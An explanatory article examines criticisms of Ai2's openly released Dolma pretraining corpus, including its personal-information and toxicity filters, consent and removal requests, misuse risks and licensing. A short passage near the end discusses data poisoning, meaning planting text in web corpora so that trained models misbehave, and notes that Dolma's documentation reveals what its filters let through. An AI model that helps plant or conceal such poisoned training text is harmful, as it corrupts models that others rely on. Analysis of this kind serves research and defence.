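# Criticisms of openly releasing pretraining corpora, and Luca Soldaini's responses

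## What Dolma is and why its makers published it

Dolma is a pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English text. A pretraining corpus is the very large collection of documents on which a language model learns to predict the next piece of text. This first stage of training, called pretraining, gives the model most of its abilities. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit research institute in Seattle, put Dolma online in August 2023. Luca Soldaini and Kyle Lo of Ai2 led the work. Ai2 built the corpus to train OLMo, a family of language models (spelled Olmo from version 3) that it publishes together with their training data and code.

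Text collected in bulk from the web contains people's contact details, abuse, pornography, and writing whose authors never agreed to its use. A public release lets anyone with enough disk space download all of it. Critics object to web corpora for each of these reasons, and Dolma's makers anticipated the objections in their papers. The weight these objections deserve depends partly on what a public release achieves that a private corpus would not.

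Most developers keep their corpora private. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) reviewed what the leading developers had disclosed. The makers of Llama 2 and Mistral had published model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but no training data. Google had said that PaLM 2's corpus was larger than its predecessor's, named the broad kinds of document in it, and reported filtering out personal information without explaining how. Some models did have public corpora, such as Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, but the strongest open models of the time did not.

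Developers seldom explain this secrecy, though some of the reasons are practical. On the podcast Interconnects, Soldaini described constant offers from people selling data, who lose interest once Ai2 asks whether it may release what it buys. Lo agreed that a lab could move faster by keeping its data private, and called the extra work a "time sink". (The transcript is machine-made and its speaker labels are unreliable, so these attributions are slightly uncertain.) Lawsuits over copyrighted training text are probably another reason, since potential plaintiffs can see exactly what a developer used if the corpus is published.

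### What the corpus contains

Soldaini recalled in the same interview that the team had hoped to use someone else's corpus, but that the public portion of Falcon, a corpus from the United Arab Emirates, was too small for the two trillion tokens they wanted to train on. So they assembled their own from six sources. The figures here are for version 1.6, which the 2024 paper documents.

| Source | Kind of text | Documents (millions) | Tokens (billions) |
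|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | web pages | 3,734 | 2,479 |
| GitHub | computer code | 210 | 411 |
| Reddit | social media posts | 377 | 89 |
| Semantic Scholar | scientific papers | 38.8 | 70 |
| Project Gutenberg | public-domain books | 0.056 | 6.0 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | encyclopedic text | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| Total | | 4,367 | 3,059 |

Web pages make up about four fifths of the tokens. They come from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages collected since 2007. (Elsewhere the paper gives somewhat lower figures, 2.28 trillion tokens for the web and 80 billion for Reddit.)

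The team started with about 200 terabytes of raw text and ended with 11. Most of the cutting happened in the web portion, which came from 25 of Common Crawl's periodic snapshots, dated 2020 to 2023. The team first used an existing program, CCNet, to discard pages that did not appear to be in English and paragraphs that recur across many pages, such as menus and headers. This reduced 175.1 terabytes to 27.7. The team then removed repeat copies of pages with the same web address, which made up 53.2% of the remaining documents, followed by documents with duplicate text. It next applied rules to remove text that did not look like prose, and filtered for toxic text and personal information. Finally, it deleted duplicate paragraphs.

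To choose among filters, the team ran data ablations. They trained a small model of 1.2 billion parameters on up to 150 billion tokens of filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compared the two on eight sets of test questions. But they mostly followed earlier developers' practices where those had been described, because they wanted Dolma to resemble the corpora behind other companies' models closely enough for findings about one to be informative about the others. This aim conflicts with thorough cleaning, which makes a corpus less like the ones other developers train on.

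No one knows everything that is in Dolma, and Soldaini and colleagues list this among the paper's limitations. They write that people cannot inspect Dolma's four billion documents by hand and that search tools cover only parts of the corpus. They conclude that they cannot fully describe its potential harms.

Several versions have followed. Version 1.7, released in April 2024, has 2.3 trillion tokens, according to VentureBeat. Ai2 moved Dolma to a more permissive licence the same month. In late 2024, Ai2 released the data for OLMo 2 under other names, olmo-mix-1124 and dolmino-mix-1124. Soldaini has updated both, according to their profile on Hugging Face, the site that hosts the files. Dolma 3 came out with Olmo 3 in November 2025. The items Ai2 posted between August and November 2026 include Olmo-core 3, a new version of its training software, but no new Dolma.

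### The argument for release

Soldaini and colleagues give two main reasons for publishing the data. One is that it helps people who use models. Models tend to do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data, and social biases in that data can carry over into their output. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient notes would therefore choose better if it knew what text the model was trained on.

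The other reason is research. Scientists want to know when models memorise and repeat passages, whether test questions have leaked into the training text (known as contamination, which inflates test scores), and which documents a given answer draws on. To answer these questions, a researcher who has only the model has to guess what was in the training documents.

These reasons support slightly different policies. Most users would need only a good description, which Ai2 provides in a datasheet, a standard questionnaire on a dataset's origin, contents, processing and risks. The research requires the text itself, but an opponent of release could still propose giving vetted researchers access under contract, or offering a search tool instead of a download. Such restricted access would suit someone who wants to look up a passage better than someone who wants to alter the data and retrain a model,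 and whoever ran the scheme would decide who may check the developer's claims.

By April 2024, researchers had already used Dolma to predict which data closed models might have trained on and to experiment with cheaper training methods, according to Ai2's *Making a switch* (2024). More recent studies are a better test of the research argument for releasing Dolma, because they report findings that depended on having the corpus.

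The clearest example is a study by Glenn Matlin and Chandreyi Chakraborty at Georgia Tech, described in Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026). They wanted to know where a model's social reasoning comes from, meaning its ability to interpret people's beliefs, emotions and intentions. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model's answer to a test question would change if a given training document had counted for slightly more or less. Dolma 3 has about 1.26 billion documents, too many to score individually, so they sampled 5.68 million across 576 categories of topic and format. They then measured each category's influence on four tests: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, one covering social science and the other covering science and engineering.

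The two social tests drew on different kinds of text. The profile for social-science knowledge looked much like those for the scientific tests, which relied on expository writing such as technical documentation. SocialIQA showed unusually heavy influence from literature, pages about social life, customer support and question-and-answer threads. Matlin and Chakraborty then made Olmo 3 "unlearn" the most influential documents in the literature category, and its SocialIQA score fell further than when they removed random documents from the same category.

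That comparison is good evidence that the influence scores pick out documents that matter. It is weaker evidence for the broader claim about literature, since both sets of deleted documents came from that category, and unlearning only approximates training a model without the text. The account also comes from Ai2, which has an interest in showing that its data is useful. Still, nobody could have done the study with model weights alone, because the method requires documents that the model is known to have trained on. The team scored less than half a percent of the corpus, so a critic could fairly argue that a well-chosen sample might have been enough for this study.

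A sample of the corpus would not be enough to check for contamination (test questions in the training data), because a single leaked document can matter. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) briefly reports that Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) to show that paraphrased test questions can inflate apparent progress. The original Dolma toolkit looked for test questions by flagging duplicates, which misses reworded ones. An outsider with only the finished model would see a high score and have little way of telling whether the model had learned the subject or been trained on the questions.

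Some people benefit from the corpus without downloading it. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which Soldaini co-authored with many others, presents a tool that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training text within moments. Users can check the matching passages, though a match does not prove that the passage caused the output.

All of these findings are about Olmo models. Whether they hold for large companies' models, which are much more widely used, depends on how similar those companies' data is to Olmo's, and outsiders cannot check that. The strongest argument for release is therefore that it lets scientists study some models completely.

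### How the team weighed harm

McKay reports in *Allen Institute Unveils Dolma, Largest Open Training Dataset for Large Language Models* that Ai2 named five principles at the launch in 2023: openness, representativeness, size, reproducibility and risk mitigation. These can conflict, and in the 2024 paper Soldaini and colleagues write that they believe in compromising on reproducibility, performance and extensibility "in cases of significant harm to individuals".

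Giving up any of the three is a real loss. If Ai2 deletes a page at the request of the person it describes, nobody can afterwards train exactly the same model from the current files. If a filter removes useful text along with harmful text, models may perform worse. A corpus with parts missing is also harder for others to build on. Under the rule, these interests should give way, but it does not define how much harm counts as significant. Because the rule is about individuals, it is easier to apply to a leaked phone number, which harms an identifiable person, than to misuse of a model or the lost income of writers in general.

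Besides relying on the rule, the team consulted legal and ethics experts early in the project and judged design decisions case by case on their advice. They thought a corpus could hurt people by making the information in it easier to find, or by helping someone train a model that discloses personal details or produces toxic text. Much of Dolma's text was already on the public web, so in both cases the harm to weigh is any harm the release causes beyond what the same text already causes by being online.

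Openness changed what went into the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues take openness to mean sharing the data and documenting how they made it, and they acknowledge that this sometimes forced them to depart from known recipes. They left out Books3, a collection of books at the centre of copyright lawsuits, although the first Llama model was trained on it. They also filtered personal information, a step that earlier recipes had not discussed. A team that expects strangers to search its data has reason to be more careful with it. Critics tend to leave out this point in favour of release, though the extra care may not have been sufficient.

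### Soldaini's part

The 2024 paper has 36 authors, so its "we" rarely means Soldaini alone. According to its list of contributions, Soldaini and Lo led the project and took part in every aspect of it, including discussions with the legal and ethics committees. They also handled the talks with lawyers that informed the choice of sources. Soldaini developed the filter for personal information with Lo and Abhilasha Ravichander, and Khyathi Chandu and Aakanksha Naik developed the toxicity filter. David Atkinson, Jesse Dodge, Jennifer Dumas and Crystal Nam did most of the work on licensing and release policy, while Soldaini and Lo gave feedback and handled the technical side of the release.

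In their individual statements, Soldaini mostly discusses the harm done by secrecy. They earned a doctorate in information retrieval at Georgetown University and worked in Amazon's Alexa division before joining Ai2. Their homepage, *Luca Soldaini*, describes a research focus on "maximizing transparency". In the abstract of a 2025 talk, *OLMo & Friends*, Soldaini argued that the opacity of AI labs makes research on language models difficult and limits progress in the field. On the podcast, they argued for releasing every component because researchers need these tools to study language models.

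Soldaini has made more modest claims about Dolma's design. In the launch post, which Voicebot's *Allen Institute for AI Releases Largest Open Text Dataset Ever* quotes, they called the team's approach the most appropriate one for a first attempt but added that "that doesn't mean it's the best or only way". Some of Soldaini's later work explores other ways. The csauthors.net list of their 2025 papers includes one on a corpus made only of public-domain and openly licensed text, and another on teaching models to understand high-risk material without generating it.

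Soldaini and Lo, who led Dolma, no longer work at Ai2. In May 2026 GeekWire reported that they were among at least ten former Ai2 staff who had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Microsoft confirmed the hires, and Ai2 confirmed the departures. Ai2's board chair, Bill Hilf, had said in March that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Ai2 remains responsible for the published corpus, including requests to remove text from it.

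## Personal information in the corpus and how it is removed

A pretraining corpus can expose personal information in two ways. Someone can search the published files and find a stranger's phone number, or a model trained on the files can repeat the number to a user. Keeping the corpus private prevents the public from searching it, but a company can still release a model that repeats its contents. Researchers have measured both problems in corpora similar to Dolma.

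### The reply that the text was already public

In the datasheet for Dolma 1.0, Soldaini and colleagues acknowledge that the corpus may contain personal or financial information that web users "chose to put publicly online". They reply that they used only public sources, and that the text "is or has been accessible" to anyone with a browser.

In *Detecting Personal Information in Training Corpora*, Subramani, Luccioni and colleagues (2023) examined C4, an older cleaned web corpus that Dolma includes after further filtering. They read the 100 documents with the most detected personal items, which had between 999 and 6,888 each. Of these, 31 were lists of mobile phone numbers with their owners' full names, eight were US voter records with names, addresses and voter numbers, and five were logs of bank transactions with account numbers. Few of the people listed can have chosen to post this information.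 Two of the study's four authors, Nishant Subramani and Jesse Dodge, also worked on Dolma, so this criticism of web corpora comes partly from Dolma's own team.

The words "has been" also cover pages that no longer exist. Suppose a woman leaves a violent partner and persuades a club to delete her new address from its website. Search engines will eventually drop the page, but a corpus built from an earlier snapshot keeps it. The 2023 study lists victims of stalking and domestic abuse among those who need to be able to remove such information. Permanence is an advantage for research, and the datasheet presents it that way, since the snapshots should stay fixed and available even though the original pages may disappear.

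For web pages, the harm added by releasing Dolma is probably modest, because Common Crawl had already gathered most of the data and anyone can download the same pages from it without any masking. Dolma does make personal information easier to search for, since its cleaned web text takes up under 10 terabytes, a small fraction of the raw archive.

The Reddit posts in Dolma came from Pushshift, an archive that no longer distributes them. Soldaini and colleagues note that the remaining copies are on file-sharing networks and some web archives. When the team collected the data in 2023, it discarded posts marked as deleted, but posts that their authors deleted later are still in the corpus.

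### How the filter works

The filter, which Soldaini helped to write, uses regular expressions. These are patterns that describe the shape of text, such as three digits, a hyphen and four more digits. The filter has one pattern for email addresses, one for phone numbers and one for IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet.

The program counts the matches on each page. If there are one to five, it replaces each with a placeholder that names the kind of item. If there are six or more, it deletes the whole page, because the team reasoned that a page full of contact details is likely to disclose other personal information too.

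Treatment varies by source. For Reddit, the main text of the 2024 paper describes deleting any post with a match, because posts are short, but the datasheet in the same paper describes masking. For code, the team also ran a program to find passwords and similar secrets, and deleted any file that contained one. The team did not apply the patterns to the scientific papers, books or encyclopedia articles.

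Suppose a choir's web page reports that Jane Doe of 14 Elm Street is back after surgery and lists several ways to reach her and other members. The filter would treat these items as follows.

| Text on the page | Outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| (206) 555-0123 | caught | fits the US phone pattern |
| 206 555 0123 | missed | the pattern allows a hyphen, a dot or nothing before the last four digits, but not a space |
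| +1-206-555-0123 | missed | the pattern needs a space before the area code |
| 020 7946 0123 | missed | UK numbers group their digits differently |
| jane@example.org | caught | fits the email pattern |
| jane [at] example.org | missed | there is no @ sign |
| Jane Doe, 14 Elm Street | never sought | no pattern covers names or home addresses |
| "back after surgery" | never sought | no pattern covers health |

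Anyone reading the masked page could still learn who Jane Doe is, where she lives and that she has been ill. Subramani and colleagues proposed a four-step risk scale in 2023. Its highest category, "extreme risk", includes information that both identifies a person and reveals something sensitive about them.

The table follows the patterns printed in the 2024 datasheet, but corrects the labels for phone numbers and IP addresses, which the datasheet swaps. The datasheet's "IP addresses" pattern matches ten digits grouped like a US phone number, and its "Phone numbers" pattern matches four numbers up to 255 separated by dots. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) prints nearly identical patterns under the correct names. Even if Dolma's code had the same error, it would still mask both kinds of item, but with the wrong placeholders.

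### Why the team chose patterns

The main alternative was Presidio, a Microsoft tool that combines patterns with trained models and can look for names. Soldaini and colleagues judged it impractical for a corpus of Dolma's size and accepted some loss of accuracy for speed. They estimate that simple filtering rules would take about five days to process 200 terabytes on a machine with 192 virtual processors. A detector a hundred times slower would need more than a year.

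The team seems to have lost little accuracy on the items it looked for. In 2023, Subramani and colleagues checked 200 random detections in C4 for each type and method, scoring how well the flagged text overlapped with a real item.

| Type of item | Presidio | Patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 99.0% | 98.3% |
| Phone number | 94.4% | 90.9% |
| IP address | 25.9% | 49.8% |
| US Social Security number | 46.3% | 24.7% |
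| Credit card number | 13.1% | 11.9% |
| International bank account number | 98.5% | 15.2% |
| Name | 52.3% | not attempted |

Presidio was barely better on email addresses and phone numbers, and worse on IP addresses. It flagged 1.44 billion names in C4 with about 50% accuracy, so masking them all would have damaged much ordinary text, including text about public figures. The case for not masking international bank account numbers is weaker, since Presidio recognised them reliably, although it found only 4,777 in C4.

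These scores describe only the text that a detector flags. Estimating how many phone numbers like "206 555 0123" it misses would require reading unflagged pages, which the study did not do.

In their 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues say that Dolma's filter uses the detectors from *What's In My Big Data?*, a 2023 analysis of web corpora that Soldaini co-wrote. They tested these detectors on the Pile, a corpus that mixes web text with code, mathematics and patents, and found that almost none of the phone matches they checked were phone numbers. Their own detectors reject impossible area codes, ignore numbers that follow words such as "patent" or "ISBN", and also catch US numbers with the country code. These detectors were correct about 30% of the time.

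The result probably differs from the 90.9% measured in C4 because the studies used different patterns and because technical documents contain many ten-digit numbers that aren't phone numbers. If so, Dolma's filter works much better on ordinary web pages than on code, where it may mostly mask harmless digits. Such mistakes damage the text but don't expose anyone. The 2026 detectors show that the team could have fixed some of the gaps without losing the speed of pattern matching.

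### How much the filter removed

The 2024 paper gives two incompatible sets of figures. In the main text, Soldaini and colleagues report masking personal information in 0.02% of web documents and deleting 0.001% of the documents. The datasheet at the back gives 0.05% for masking and 0.11% for deletion, without specifying whether these are shares of documents or of text. The August 2023 datasheet has the same two figures, so they may be left over from an earlier version of the corpus.

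If the percentages apply to the 3.7 billion web documents in version 1.6, the main text implies about 750,000 masked pages and 37,000 deleted ones, while the datasheet implies 1.9 million masked and 4.1 million deleted.

The 2023 audit of C4 slightly supports the main text's account over the datasheet's. Subramani and colleagues found that about 98% of documents with any personal information had six or fewer items, so masking should be far more common than deletion. The main text matches this, but the datasheet reports deletion as twice as common as masking.

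But the figures in Dolma's main text look too low. The audit's patterns matched 8.7 million email addresses in C4's 365 million documents. Even at an average of six addresses per affected page, that is 1.45 million pages, or 0.4% of the corpus, twenty times the 0.02% that Dolma reports masking. Some of the gap may come from earlier cleaning, which removed the repeated headers and footers where websites often put contact details. The rest could be because the reported figures are wrong or the filter missed many addresses. Either way, 0.02% is not a reliable estimate of how many pages contained personal information.

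### Tracing a masked page to its original

Each web document in Dolma includes the URL of its source page. Soldaini and colleagues point out that users can match these URLs with Common Crawl's files to recover the original page. The original still contains any phone numbers that Dolma masks, and a searcher can use Dolma's placeholders to identify which pages to look up. This conflicts with one of Ai2's aims at launch, which McKay describes as ensuring that nobody could trace web content back to real people.

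Removing the web addresses would hinder researchers, who use them to study where a model's knowledge comes from, and Ai2, which needs them to find a page that somebody wants removed. It would also do little to stop a determined person, who could search Common Crawl for a distinctive sentence from the masked page. Masking keeps casual readers from seeing a phone number, but it is more useful for keeping the number out of models.

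### Models that repeat personal details

In a 2026 study, Subramani and colleagues measured how often models repeat such details. They collected 483 real email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses from the Pile and tested six Pythia models trained on that corpus. For each item, they gave the model up to 80 tokens of the text that came before it in the original document, then let the model continue with the most likely next token each time.

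The largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, reproduced 13.6% of the items exactly. It completed almost 20% of the email addresses and 14% of the IP addresses, but only 3% of phone numbers without a country code and 5% of those with one. The smallest model, with 160 million parameters, reproduced 2.7% of the items.

Some of these addresses may be guessed rather than memorized. Given "Jane Doe, Example Ltd", a model can often produce her email address from the usual format, and the experiment has no comparison group of addresses absent from the Pile. A correct guess exposes the person just as much, but masking the address in the training data would not prevent it.

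The study used Pythia rather than OLMo partly because Dolma had already been filtered, so its results show what can happen without a filter. A model cannot memorise a number from a page where a placeholder has replaced it, though it may still learn the number from another page where the filter missed it. In the Dolma team's tests with small models, neither masking nor deletion had a measurable effect on performance, which Soldaini and colleagues attribute to the tiny share of text involved. That result supports using better patterns for the same three kinds of item. It is weak evidence about the effect of masking names, which would change far more of the text.

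The 2023 and 2026 studies both depended on corpora that anyone can download. Outsiders cannot count the phone numbers in a private corpus or check what its owner's filter missed. This is a point in favour of release, but the benefit goes mainly to researchers and future users, while the people whose details are in the files bear the risk.

### Consent and requests for removal

Ai2 did not ask for consent from the people who appear in Dolma. In the 2023 datasheet, Soldaini and colleagues explain that they followed the practice of similar projects. They did not inform web page authors either, and mention only that website logs would record visits from Common Crawl's crawler. Those logs are available to the site's operator but not to the people the site describes, and they contain nothing about Dolma. The ethics committee that reviewed the plans included members from outside Ai2.

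The team's practical reason is that most web text has no identifiable author. Many people post anonymously on purpose, and the datasheet calls attempts to identify them "ethically fraught". This is a good reason not to track down anonymous authors, but it applies less well to people whose names and phone numbers are in the text.

In the 2024 paper, Soldaini and colleagues also consider data trusts and licensing schemes, which let people explicitly agree to the use of their text. They decided against these for the time being because no leading model was trained on such data, so a corpus built that way would be less representative of current practice. By this reasoning, open corpora would not rely on explicit consent until the leading developers did.

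The datasheet template includes a question about whether the corpus complies with the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. In 2023 the team answered by citing the filter, limits on access, the licence and the chance to request removal, without saying yes or no. Ai2 replaced that licence in April 2024, which makes the removal process more important.

Anyone can use an online form to ask Ai2 to remove text "from or about them", so a person can object to a page that someone else wrote. But most people in Dolma will probably never learn that they are in it, because Ai2 does not notify them and searching the corpus properly means downloading terabytes of text. OLMoTrace, a tool that matches a model's output to its training data, would reveal a passage only if the model reproduced some of it.

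A successful request does not affect copies that others have already downloaded, or models already trained on them. Ai2 could once have partly addressed this by contacting users and asking them to delete a page. On the original download page, Soldaini and colleagues required users to accept terms that let Ai2 use their details for legal notices, and the 2023 datasheet said Ai2 might email them about critical updates in exceptional cases. The 2024 datasheet leaves out the emails and advises users to track versions themselves.

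There is little evidence of how Ai2 has handled removal requests. As of July 2026, the Hugging Face repository where Soldaini and colleagues published Dolma had not changed for more than two years, and the last change was to metadata. But the repository holds only 1.39 megabytes, including a folder of download links, so Ai2 could have edited the text files elsewhere without leaving a trace there. Ai2 does not appear to have published how many requests it received or how many pages it removed.

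## Toxic text, misuse and the change of licence

Abuse is harder to detect automatically than a phone number because it has no fixed form. Soldaini and colleagues write that toxicity also has no single definition, and that the beliefs of the people who label examples influence what gets flagged. Developers filter toxic text mainly so that their models are less likely to produce it. Some developers instead keep such text in the corpus and deal with toxic output in a later stage of training, as Meta appears to have done with Llama 2.

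Other researchers had already found hateful text in web corpora, so Dolma's team was anticipating this objection rather than answering a critic of Dolma.

### How the toxicity filter works

The filter consists of two FastText classifiers, which sort text quickly by the words and short phrases in it. The team trained both on Jigsaw Toxic Comments, a set of forum comments, some unlabelled and others with labels such as "threat", "insult", "obscene" and "identity hate". They trained the "hate" classifier to identify comments with any label, except those labelled only "obscene", and the "NSFW" (not safe for work) classifier to identify those labelled "obscene".

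Each classifier scores every sentence on a web page from 0 to 1, and the program deletes any sentence that scores above 0.4 and keeps the rest of the page. (One answer in the datasheet describes removing whole documents instead, which contradicts the datasheet's list of processing steps.) Deleting single sentences saves a lot of harmless text, but it may remove the slurs from an abusive page and leave its argument in the corpus.

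The classifiers learned from hostile comments, so they probably recognise hostile wording better than hateful ideas, and a racist essay in polite language could pass. Soldaini and colleagues point out that the NSFW classifier looks for toxic comments on sexual or obscene topics rather than sexual content in general, so ordinary pornography can remain.

The team also ran the classifiers on Reddit posts, and dropped posts that moderators had removed or that their authors had marked as "over 18". It excluded everything from 26,123 subreddits, or topic forums. This blocklist merges several existing lists of banned subreddits and adds any subreddit where more than 10% of posts were tagged NSFW. The datasheet lists no toxicity filter for the code, scientific papers, books or encyclopedia articles.

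### The threshold experiment

To choose the cut-off score, the team trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on web text filtered at two very different levels.

| Cut-off score | Share of content removed | Performance on test questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5.5–7.3% | generally lower |
| 0.0004 | 29.1–34.9% | generally higher |

The stricter filter removed about five times as much text and generally produced better models, but the team chose the looser threshold of 0.4 to keep the minimum number of tokens it needed. Its filters removed mostly different text, so together they cut more than expected.

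Ai2 used 25 of the 97 Common Crawl snapshots available by February 2024, enough to reach its target of two to three trillion tokens while keeping storage and computing costs down. It could have applied a stricter filter and made up for the lost text by collecting more web pages, but at greater expense.

Even without more pages, the stricter filter might have left enough text. Version 1.6 has about 2.5 trillion tokens from the web. If the stricter cut-off had removed the share measured in the experiment, about 1.8 trillion of these would have remained, and the whole corpus would have had roughly 2.4 trillion tokens. That is within the stated target range, though the experiment's percentages may not carry over to the finished corpus. The team may have been aiming near the top of that range.

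The team's rule for weighing harm allows it to sacrifice performance to prevent significant harm to individuals. Here it didn't have to, because the stricter filter also improved performance. The team based its decision on the size of the corpus, a factor the rule doesn't include.

It is less clear that the stricter filter would have made models safer. The experiment measured how well models answered questions and predicted text, not how often they produced abuse. Most sentences score close to 0 or close to 1, so a cut-off of 0.0004 mainly removes additional sentences that the classifiers considered almost certainly harmless. The better results may have come from removing poor writing that happened to score slightly above zero.

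Soldaini and colleagues promised that future versions would start with more of Common Crawl and use stricter cut-offs. Their paper reports that models trained on version 1.7 performed significantly better, but it gives no new toxicity cut-off for that version, so the improvement does not show that they kept the promise.

According to the datasheet in the same paper, however, the filter tagged 1.01% of data for removal at the same cut-off of 0.4. Soldaini and colleagues had published the same number in August 2023, so it may describe the first version of the corpus, or measure something other than the "content" in the experiment. The paper's figures for how much toxic text the team removed differ by a factor of five or more.

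### Whether the filter silences minority speech

A filter can also mistake a minority group's ordinary language for abuse and remove it, so models learn less from that group's writing. Soldaini and colleagues cite earlier research that found existing methods discriminate against minority groups, and they tested their own classifier for this bias.

They collected comments from country-specific subreddits with more than 50,000 comments each and calculated the share that the classifier marked as toxic. The shares differed by less than 5% between any two countries. They concluded that the classifier had little or no bias between national varieties of English.

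The test assumes, as the paper acknowledges, that most people who post in a country's subreddit live there and speak its variety of English, and that real toxicity is about equally common in every country's subreddit. If one subreddit is more polite than another, equal rates of flagging would be a sign of bias.

A difference of less than 5% can also be large in relative terms. Suppose the classifier flags 4% of comments from one country and 8% from another. These rates would pass the test if the reported limit is in percentage points, as seems likely, but the second country's speakers would lose text at twice the rate.

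The larger weakness is that countries are a poor stand-in for minorities. Most of the concern is about groups within a country, such as speakers of African American English, whose comments would be mixed with everyone else's in a national forum. The team could have checked for this more directly by running the toxicity classifier on one of the collections it used to test its models, which contains balanced sets of tweets labelled as African American or white-aligned English.

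The blocklist raises the same concern, and the dialect test does not cover it. A support forum about sexual health could exceed the 10% limit for NSFW tags and lose every post, including the harmless ones.

This objection conflicts with the case for a stricter filter. The authors describe cut-offs between 0.1 and 0.9 as reasonable and expect similar results anywhere in that range. A cut-off of 0.0004 is far below that range and would remove about a third of the text on very slight evidence of toxicity. Anyone who wants Ai2 to adopt it would first need to show whose writing it would remove.

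### Misuse of an open corpus

Someone who wants to train a harmful model needs expensive hardware as well as text. Even the 1.2-billion-parameter experiments ran on 64 specialised processors. Someone with that much hardware could probably also prepare their own text from Common Crawl, particularly since Ai2 publishes its processing code. Dolma adds to the risk by saving such a person months of work, but it doesn't let them do anything they couldn't do already.

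Most people who want a harmful model would do better to start from a finished one. *OLMo* (2024), the paper on the first models trained on Dolma, reports that the 7-billion-parameter OLMo produced toxic text much less often on the ToxiGen test as Ai2 trained it further.

| Stage of OLMo-7B | Toxic output on ToxiGen |
|---|---|
| After pretraining | 81.4% |
| After training on example conversations | 14.4% |
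| After further training on people's or models' preferences between answers | 1.7% |

The filter did not prevent the pretrained model from producing abuse when prompted for it. The table cannot show whether the filter helped at all, because the team did not test the same model trained on unfiltered text. For ordinary users, the later training seems to matter much more than the filter. Llama 2's chat version scored 0.0% although its makers apparently did not filter for toxicity. But Ai2 publishes OLMo's weights from every stage, so anyone can download the version without this later training.

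The corpus is more useful to someone who wants to change what a model knows. Ai2 argues in *Olmo 3* (2025), its announcement of a later family of models, that many worthwhile changes require adding specialist knowledge deep in the development process, so people need access to the whole process. If so, that access also helps someone who wants to add dangerous specialist knowledge.

The toxicity filter offers little protection against dangerous technical information, because a calm description of how to do something dangerous contains no insults or obscenities and would score close to zero. None of the filters in Dolma's documentation targets such material, and the corpus includes about 39 million scientific papers. A separate filter could keep dangerous knowledge out of models that well-meaning people train on Dolma, though it would also remove some legitimate science. It would not stop a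 determined person with the corpus and the training code from putting the missing text back. Soldaini's later work explores models that understand such material without generating it, as an alternative to deletion.

### The reply in the OLMo paper

The ethics statement in *OLMo* is the fullest answer to the misuse objection, though it gives the whole team's position, not Soldaini's personal view. It concedes that people may use the models in unintended and harmful ways, but argues that openness will speed up research on understanding and reducing those harms, because more people can try different approaches. It adds that other developers had released comparable models under very permissive licences in the previous year, so a stricter licence "would not remove the overall risk in the field".

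That last claim is true but modest. A stricter licence could reduce the risk without removing it, and the statement does not discuss by how much. Every developer can also use the same reasoning by pointing to the others' releases, so the total amount released keeps growing although no single release seems to make a difference.

The argument is strongest when close substitutes exist, as they did for OLMo's weights. Ai2 describes the largest Olmo 3 reasoning model as narrowing the gap to the best open-weight models of similar size, such as Qwen 3, so someone looking for a capable model to misuse still has alternatives. The training data has fewer substitutes. Dolma was the largest public corpus of its kind at its launch, according to The Decoder's *AI2 releases Dolma, the largest open-source dataset for LLMs*, and few developers of strong models publish their training data. To extend the reply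 from models to corpora, the team would need to argue that Common Crawl is already a close enough substitute, which it probably is for toxic web text.

### Contamination of training data

Openness could also aid data poisoning, which means planting text in a corpus so that models trained on it misbehave. An attacker can learn from Dolma's documentation where its text came from, which periods it covers and what the filters remove.

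Editing a web page today cannot contaminate the snapshots already in Dolma, but it could contaminate later versions and datasets that other developers build with a similar recipe. Much of that recipe was already public, because the first Llama paper had listed Common Crawl, Wikipedia and GitHub among its sources. Dolma mainly added the exact filtering rules, which show what sort of text gets through. Planted text need not be toxic or contain personal information, so the filters for these would be a weak defence even if they were secret.

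Soldaini and colleagues treat adversarial attacks as a reason for release, listing them among the topics that scientists need open corpora to study and citing 2021 work on concealed poisoning. Anyone who suspects that a model has learned from planted text can search an open corpus for it, but with a private corpus they have to rely on the developer to look. Searching helps only if someone knows what to look for. People who plant text can use the documentation immediately, before defenders have a suspicion to follow up.

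### The first licence

Ai2 originally relied on a licence as well as filters to limit misuse. In its August 2023 newsletter, Ai2 (2023) argued that regulating harmful uses takes time, and presented its ImpACT licences as something an institution could do in the meantime. Jennifer Dumas, Ai2's general counsel, led the project, according to GeekWire's *Allen Institute for AI takes new approach to managing AI risks*. The idea came from Alvaro Herrasti, an Ai2 researcher who proposed a "software license for the common good" at an internal event in 2022.

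The terms of most licences depend on whether the item is software, data or a model. Under ImpACT, they depended on risk, which a group of lawyers, ethicists and scientists rated low, medium or high for each item. Ai2 rated Dolma medium risk. Users could not pass on the corpus unchanged, but they could publish derivatives if they bound their own users to the same use restrictions and published a short impact report on each derivative. Ai2 defined derivatives to include any model trained on part of the data and any application containing such a model.

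Enforcement depended heavily on trust. Ai2 described the impact reports as good-faith self-reporting that would take a few minutes. If a user broke the use restrictions and did not resolve the violation within 30 days, Ai2 could end the licence and publicly name the user. To download Dolma, people had to give their name, organisation, location, email address and intended use, but the form on the original download page then granted access automatically.

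The licence also did not cover Ai2's processing code, and people could get two of Dolma's components without accepting the ImpACT terms. Ai2 had already released those components, the C4 web corpus and the peS2o collection of scientific papers, under ODC-By, a licence that permits almost any use with attribution.

### The move to ODC-By

Some critics complained that ImpACT restricted too much. The Decoder reported that critics thought Dolma's licence had too many clauses for the corpus to count as open source. On Dolma's discussion page, the user hac541309 asked whether Ai2 was entitled to put its own terms on Wikipedia articles and public-domain books (*Compatibility of ImpACT MR license with wikipedia, project gutenberg etc*).

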